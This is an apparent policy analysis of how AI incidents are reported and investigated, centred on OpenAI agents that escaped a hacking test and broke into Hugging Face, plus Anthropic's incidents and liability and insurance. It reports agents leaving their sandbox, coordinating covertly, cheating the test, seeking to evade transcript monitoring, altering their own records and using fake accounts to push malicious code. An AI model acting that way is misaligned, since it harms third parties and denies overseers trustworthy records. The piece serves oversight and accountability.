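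The most useful federal document so far is voluntary. On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed, explicitly or implicitly. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agent's actions count as instructed, so they are not a control incident.

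A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An agent that found an unguarded route out of its test environment but did not use it would probably qualify.

The Hugging Face breach easily fits the federal definition, and so do Anthropic's visa applications, as Hoefer suggests. The federal definition depends on whether the agent crossed a boundary, while the state definitions mostly depend on whether someone was hurt. Investigators would learn more under the federal definition because it covers failures of control that happened to do little damage.

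The recommended practices also include preserving evidence, tracing root causes, strengthening controls before restarting the agents, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but developers are not required to follow any of them.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices is the closest thing to NHTSA's general power over dangerous defects. Its settlements have bound technology companies to security programmes for as long as 20 years. The FTC could sue a developer that lied about its safeguards. But a finding that a developer tested a model carelessly might not prove deception or the kind of consumer injury that the FTC has to show, so this route to compulsory change is possible but not established.

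### Europe's duty to report

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to test their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These binding operational rules have applied since August 2, 2025, though they are very general.

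A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
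| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The code also expects a root cause analysis, which goes well beyond California's short statement. The developer carries out this analysis itself.

The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and on a plain reading, the Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of the listed outcomes. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents do include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding.

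OpenAI could also argue that it was exempt because it was testing the models internally. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption is harder to rely on here because the agents reached another company's servers.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. It also reported an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed the wiki report in September but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found it hard to fit the wiki incident into the Act's definition. He argued that the code makes doubtful cases easier to report by stating that a report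 is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a similar assurance in connection with the Commission's reporting template.

That assurance could encourage candour, but the Commission can still fine a developer over what its report reveals.

The Act does not mention near misses. Hennis found references to them in three parts of the code, under which developers are supposed to consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to revise their safety plans. A developer that follows the code should therefore be learning from near misses, but it doesn't have to report them to the AI Office.

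### From a report to an order

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began and days after the Hugging Face breach became public. Before then it relied heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a cybersecurity model because it could not yet require it.

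After an incident, the Commission can now investigate the developer and order it to act. First, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer to make changes, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

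The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, more than many safeguards would cost. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. At the end of November it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been required to submit the report.

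In this investigation, the Commission can demand information whether or not the event counts as a serious incident, and it can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't depend on that classification either. The classification matters much more for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about, because the Commission cannot ask about an event it has never heard of.

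The EU is therefore only a partial exception to the fourth premise. Before ordering a developer to reduce a model's risk, the Commission would have to carry out its own evaluation, even if it already had an outside investigator's report. It also has no detailed rules on how a developer should contain an agent during testing, so it would have to decide case by case whether a safeguard was good enough. It does not appear to have ordered any developer to change a model or a testing practice because of an incident.

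### Who has to investigate

The table shows the powers that each regime gives to public authorities. Reporting duties alone do not count as a power to investigate.

| Regime | Open an investigation | Compel evidence | Compel a reply to recommendations | Compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | No incident investigator; the attorney general can pursue violations | Short reports of qualifying incidents; more through legal action | No | Fines, including for breaking the developer's own framework |
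| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | No incident investigator | Reports of qualifying incidents within 72 hours | No | No detailed rules on preventing incidents |
| White House accord and task force | No legal power | No | No | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, into compliance and systemic risks | Yes, including access to the model | No general duty, though developers must answer formal demands for information | Yes, including risk reduction, withdrawal and fines |

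None of these regimes requires an independent body to find out why an AI incident happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticizes the EU in particular for not requiring an external investigation. The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI may uncover the causes of the breach, but the office is also a regulator, so its inquiry has the drawbacks that aviation avoids by separating investigation from regulation. OpenAI's staff have reason to be guarded with the office, and the office helped shape the guidance on what developers should report.

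Another part of the AI Act, Article 73, comes closer to an investigation duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires the provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This resembles the rule that protects wreckage after an air crash. But the provider investigates itself, and the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

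Independent investigators can examine some AI incidents because they happen in industries the investigators already cover. The NTSB could examine AI software involved in a plane crash, and England's HSSIB is already investigating AI note-taking in hospitals. Neither has a general mandate to investigate an AI agent that escapes from a developer's test and breaks into another technology company. For incidents like that, an outside investigator needs an invitation from the developer or has to rely on what the developer and the victims publish.

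## How AI incidents were investigated in 2026

On July 29, 2026, eight days after announcing that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to admit three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. No law required OpenAI to admit them, and it was doubtful whether any law required it even to report the incident.

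OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

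### The terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators had to answer. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed.

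OpenAI also chose the period to be studied, June 26 to July 13. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26 and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. These dates are reasonable for a study of that attack, but OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, and they continued breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

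The agreement put several other subjects out of scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach had spread
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work

On similar terms, the NTSB could have described what the controller and the two crews did over the Potomac, but it could not have asked why the FAA had put a helicopter route there.

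The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased many of the more than 100 in their private version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

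### Six days instead of two

OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices. It then invited them back twice, and each visit changed what they could conclude. Their main evidence was transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board the agents had improvised.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries | State of the investigation |
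|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Better understanding, but the transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete evidence; investigators discovered that agents had altered some records |

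The investigators had asked for a much broader set of records on August 3, but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead because assembling everything would have taken substantially longer. After the second visit, the investigators' analysis suggested they were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, arrived at the 30% figure and collected the fuller set.

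OpenAI deserves credit for not publishing the earlier draft, which left out the altered records. But the investigators had no right to the missing transcripts, so the quality of their report depended on OpenAI agreeing to each further request.

They also tested whether the final set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to a specific action and another six to a particular agent, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%, but either figure is far higher than 30%.

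The investigation was quick by the standards of other industries. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the agreement with OpenAI. The NTSB took almost a year to vote on its findings about the Potomac collision, partly because it had much more to cover.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

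The most useful finding was that an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some of them for days, so those on the board had enough time and enough agents for ambitious projects.

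Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's expected answers. But they inferred from a published paper about the test that OpenAI would examine their transcripts for cheating, and they spent days looking for ways around that check. OpenAI was not using one, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

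The terms also limited how far back the investigators could trace the causes. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another so readily. The investigators could not pursue this because training was out of scope. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had trained the agents running on the research model while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available, so they may have learned the habit in training. The investigators did not see that report before publication.

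The investigators also had no access to the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the most direct experiment, which was to run the model again with solvable tasks or clearer instructions and see whether it still cheated.

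Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that some outside process had ended them, but they did not find out what it was. OpenAI's records alone might have been enough to explain what happened.

People may mean any of four things when they say that an investigation works, and the first is that it finds the cause. This investigation largely explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not establish why OpenAI's models were willing to do so or why OpenAI failed to stop them.

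### Altered records and AI analysts

AI incident investigators have to consider whether the system altered its own records, which is seldom a concern in aircraft crash investigations. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record of their actions or the results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method. The true number is probably higher, because more skilful alterations would have been harder to spot and the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about.

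The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

The investigators had even less evidence from before the attack. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on July 5 and said it preserved the contents. The investigators saw one transcript from before July 6 and none of the earlier messages. For the ten days from June 26, they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

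The three investigators also had too much evidence to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators relied on AI analysts, which searched the transcripts, picked out passages for a person to read and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

These AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

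The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to use much of the analysis from three of those searches.

More time would have helped, and so would a second analysis by another developer's model, if OpenAI had been willing to give that model access to its confidential records. But investigators could not practically have done the work without AI. An investigation body with full legal powers would face the same volume of evidence and would need to hire people who can check AI's analysis of it.

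### Whether it was independent

Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was under way, for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and for making staff available. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Some critics refused to call the report independent because OpenAI had chosen what the investigators could study, could edit what they published, and could leave them out next time if it disliked the result. These critics mostly objected to OpenAI's terms, and some praised the investigators' work.

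The investigators acknowledged some of this pressure. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside scrutiny. They wrote that these concerns had affected some judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI's need to protect trade secrets explains some of the restrictions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, doubted that AI is a special case, since outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. In aviation, though, outsiders have a legal right to that access.

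Working closely with OpenAI's staff did not in itself compromise the investigation, since the NTSB also relies on company experts. But the NTSB invites companies to join its investigations, whereas here OpenAI invited the investigators. The investigation is a good precedent for how much evidence a developer can share, but not for who decides what investigators may ask.

### OpenAI's report on itself

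OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. It ran to 37 pages against the outside investigators' 91, according to Fortune (2026). Although shorter, it covered a subject that the outsiders could not, which was how OpenAI had missed the warnings:

- **Around May 26** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and several instances of forbidden internet access.
- **On June 27** a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
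- **On July 4** the agents' heavy use of an internal system made it crash. Staff discovered the next day that it had been under the agents' control, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- **On July 7** OpenAI restarted the tests. The next day agents began using another weakness to reach the internet.

In early August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. The fuller account is in some ways worse, because some staff had noticed, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed or what it meant. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

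The FAA also failed to act on its controllers' concerns before the Potomac collision, but the NTSB could investigate why. No outsider has published an investigation of why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June, or of how the company decided it was safe to restart in July. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but was not required to publish anything they told it.

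OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The report also includes OpenAI's claim, which outsiders have not tested, that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators thought one of the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they were not allowed to assess this.

The two reports agree on the main events and differ on small points, such as whether an agent found two or 14 working Hugging Face logins. But they are not fully independent, because OpenAI saw the outsiders' drafts and used their work in its own analysis.

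### What OpenAI changed

Remediation was out of scope and the outside investigators made no recommendations to OpenAI, so the investigation cannot be judged on that basis. OpenAI wrote its own list, promising stronger security for its research systems, more monitoring of agents' written reasoning, changes to how it trains and tests models, and a more centralised response to incidents.

Some of these changes appear to be expensive. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards. The Next Web put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20%. If that figure is right, OpenAI accepted a large expense without a rule requiring it, which counts against the premise that operators refuse such changes. But OpenAI had its own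 reasons to act, since the agents had taken over some of its internal systems. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called the announced changes the least the company could do.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on whether it made the changes or whether they work, and the outside investigators have no continuing role in checking them. The EU's AI Office could demand evidence in the investigation it has already opened. It is too early to tell whether the changes have reduced harm.

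The Next Web objected that the new monitoring had not revealed the German wiki incident. That criticism is fair only if OpenAI had searched its older records, because the incident came before the break-in at Hugging Face. The case does show that outsiders can identify a likely culprit without being invited to investigate. About half the accounts on the wiki had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from the cloud service OpenAI uses. The edits also showed agents sharing ways around restrictions and setting up backup pages when moderators deleted their messages. However, only OpenAI had the records that could explain why the agents were there.

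After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer their questions. An investigation body with the power to compel evidence could have required it to answer.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure had one clear benefit. Within days, it prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, though no authority had ordered the search. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encouraged other developers to search their own test records.

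Anthropic's first search used AI to go through about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts of those tests in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the internal one before METR had published anything.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that this process found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, though the process relied on one of Anthropic's models to recognise misconduct by other models.

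The same outside company had built all four tests. The immediate cause of the incidents was a configuration error that connected the tests to the internet while Claude's instructions described them as a simulation. Such an error is easy to correct, and any developer would want to correct it. Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. That problem is harder to fix, and it is also harder to confirm that a fix has worked. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published a report on the four incidents.

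In a fifth case, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each analysed the same incident. During a test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

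The disagreement matters because better training would mean that the problem is shrinking, while awareness of the test would mean that the test no longer measures it. If only Anthropic or only the institute had investigated, readers would have seen one explanation and had less reason to doubt it.

### More access and more redaction

In the autumn, METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its models' risks. These reviews show how terms of access affect what the public learns, although they were not incident investigations.

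The first had narrow access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it, but did neither. METR's conclusions were critical, and it changed none of them during Anthropic's checks. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It considered the risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

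By the time this review came out in October, Anthropic had announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future. An assessment published on November 5 shows what wider access could involve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

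METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, as the report disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors.

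The terms did protect METR's ability to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

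Anthropic could have vetoed the first review but left it intact. It removed much of the evidence from the later assessment, probably because that assessment drew on far more secret material. Investigators who gain deeper access should expect to publish less of what they see, unless someone other than the company decides what is truly confidential. When investigators publish less, readers have to trust them more, so the investigators' independence becomes more important.

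Developers that decide when to invite investigators can control which incidents they see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The table compares the main investigations into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

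| Investigation | Who chose the scope | Evidence seen | What they published | What changed | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on Hugging Face | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message entries, nine researchers | 91 pages, after OpenAI's redactions | No recommendations to carry out | Remediation was out of scope |
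| OpenAI on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own records and staff | 37 pages | Slower development, more monitoring and promised security work | No published outside check; EU investigation open |
| Anthropic on its four incidents | Anthropic | Automated search of about 481 million transcripts | Two reports | A much wider search of its records | METR was due to receive transcripts but has apparently published no report |
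| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic on Mythos 5 | Each for its own analysis | Records of the institute's test | Separate analyses | Newer models behaved better, for disputed reasons | Each analysis provides a partial check on the other |

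## Pressures on AI developers to act on findings without a rule

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models after an accident of its own, although no authority had ordered it to. One company's response is weak evidence against the third premise of the argument for a regulator, that only enforceable rules can get expensive changes made across an industry. Refuting that premise would require some other pressure that also led developers that had no accident to make such changes.

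Under the earlier formula, an operator makes a change when s × Δp × H + r > c. Lawsuits and insurance mainly affect s, the operator's share of the harm. Customers, investors and publicity mainly affect r, the operator's gain in reputation or reliability.

### Who can sue

Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists people who could sue after an AI agent breaks into a company, including the company, its staff, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders if the company loses value. Most would probably claim negligence, which would require showing that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The developer could reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A new California law, AB 316, stops developers from blaming the AI, but they can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the injury.

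Investigators can influence these cases because each published report makes the same failure easier to foresee. The Hugging Face reports are a warning to any developer that now tests hacking agents with a possible route to the internet. A finding can therefore put more pressure on companies that took no part in the investigation, an industry-wide effect that the third premise attributes only to rules.

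The threat of lawsuits has been weak so far. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) noted that the break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused no reported damage, so claimants would have little to recover. According to Carrier Management (2026), AI-related lawsuits rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, but most concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and companies' statements to shareholders.

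Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but like prosecutors they would struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest using a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a developer might be reckless if it switched off safeguards during a test connected to outside networks. But recklessness applies only to the damage, so someone must still have intended the access.

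Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. No court has decided whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own.

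A federal appeals court considered a related question on August 4, 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose AI agent uses Amazon's website on behalf of customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, in the judges' view, the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. This reasoning reduces the legal pressure on developers whose customers direct the agents. It would probably not help OpenAI over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

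### How lawsuits discourage candour

Hoefer points out that a candid investigation report can help a claimant by recording what failed and when the company knew. For example, OpenAI's written admission that it could have responded earlier to the Hugging Face breach would be useful to a claimant alleging negligence.

Companies that suffer cyberattacks often write less down to reduce their legal risk. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers take charge of the investigation so that legal privilege will keep its findings out of court. The lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report.

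Privilege does not always keep an investigation report from the other side in a lawsuit. In January 2021 a federal court in Washington ordered a law firm to give its report on a cyberattack to a former client who was suing it, according to WSGR's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021). Rulings like this give companies even more reason to stop investigators from writing anything down. Liability can therefore raise s while leaving the company with a poorer estimate of Δp, the amount by which a change would reduce the risk.

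Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, takes the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). She argues that a company that reports incidents, learns from others and makes improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This is true of a company that acts on what it learns, but one that expects to refuse a recommendation is better off if nobody writes it down.

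US aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. The investigation would be confidential, with a separate duty to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis.

### Insurers and steam boilers

Private inspectors examined steam boilers in Britain decades before the law required inspection. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an inspection association in 1855. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon competed with the association by offering inspection and cover together.

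Neither the association nor the insurers could order an owner to repair or stop using a boiler. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy, but some owners kept using the rejected boilers, occasionally with disastrous results. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but the owners who paid for inspection were reportedly already careful. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers.

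When members of Parliament proposed compulsory boiler inspection in 1869, directors of one insurance company went to London to lobby against it, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. In 1882 Parliament chose investigation instead. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required owners or users to report an explosion within 24 hours. The Board of Trade could then appoint engineers to enter the premises, question witnesses and demand documents, and it had to publish their reports. A formal inquiry could also order anyone it had summoned to pay its costs. But the Act did not require anyone to inspect boilers before an explosion or to follow the investigators' advice.

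| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 |
| 1850s | 25 | 49 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 |
| 1878–1881, before the Act | 43 | 51 |
| 1883–1885, after the Act | 39 | 29 |

These averages, calculated from Bartrip's figures, are weak evidence that the inquiries made boilers safer. Deaths fell after the Act, but explosions fell only slightly, and one bad year, 1880, raises the earlier average. Deaths had also been declining since about 1870, even though boilers were becoming much more common. Bartrip suggests several possible causes, including stronger steel, private inspection and an 1880 law on employers' liability. Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until the Factory and Workshop Act 1901, 46 years after Fairbairn's association began.

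### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance replaces some or all of the developer's expected loss with a premium. The developer then has a reason to make a change only if the insurer lowers the premium in return. If the premium stays the same, full insurance makes the developer less careful.

Cyber insurers have often failed to reward careful customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these insurers lacked incident data, relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to price. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, a standard precaution. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can require a well-understood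 precaution without being able to measure a customer's overall risk.

Insurance coverage for damage by an escaped AI agent depends on the policy and is often unclear. Reuters reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, and that companies were unsure whether an AI agent fits the usual definition of an attacker. Older liability policies may cover AI simply because they don't mention it.

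That accidental cover may be disappearing. Carrier Management reports that Verisk, which drafts policy wording for insurers, has written three standard exclusions for generative AI. More insurers were asking state regulators to let them use the exclusions, but in July nobody knew how many would. In November Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

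Insurers that cover AI may still pay little. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers. Specialist AI policies exist, but Reuters mostly lists risks other than break-ins for them, such as poor performance and false outputs.

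If insurers refuse to cover AI agents, the developer still has a reason to be careful, since it would have to pay any damages itself. But those insurers have no reason to inspect the agents, so they cannot improve safety through inspections as boiler insurers did.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer the developers own jointly. Its author, who works for an AI insurance company, is optimistic about what such an insurer could achieve but thinks one is unlikely to form unless governments intervene. This proposal therefore also needs a rule, though the rule would govern insurance rather than how developers build their models.

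### Customers and investors

A large customer can press AI developers to act on findings by buying only from those that do. It can also require a safeguard in a contract, with the right to check that the safeguard is in place and to stop paying if it isn't. The threat of losing payment works much like a regulator's penalty, but only for developers that want the contract.

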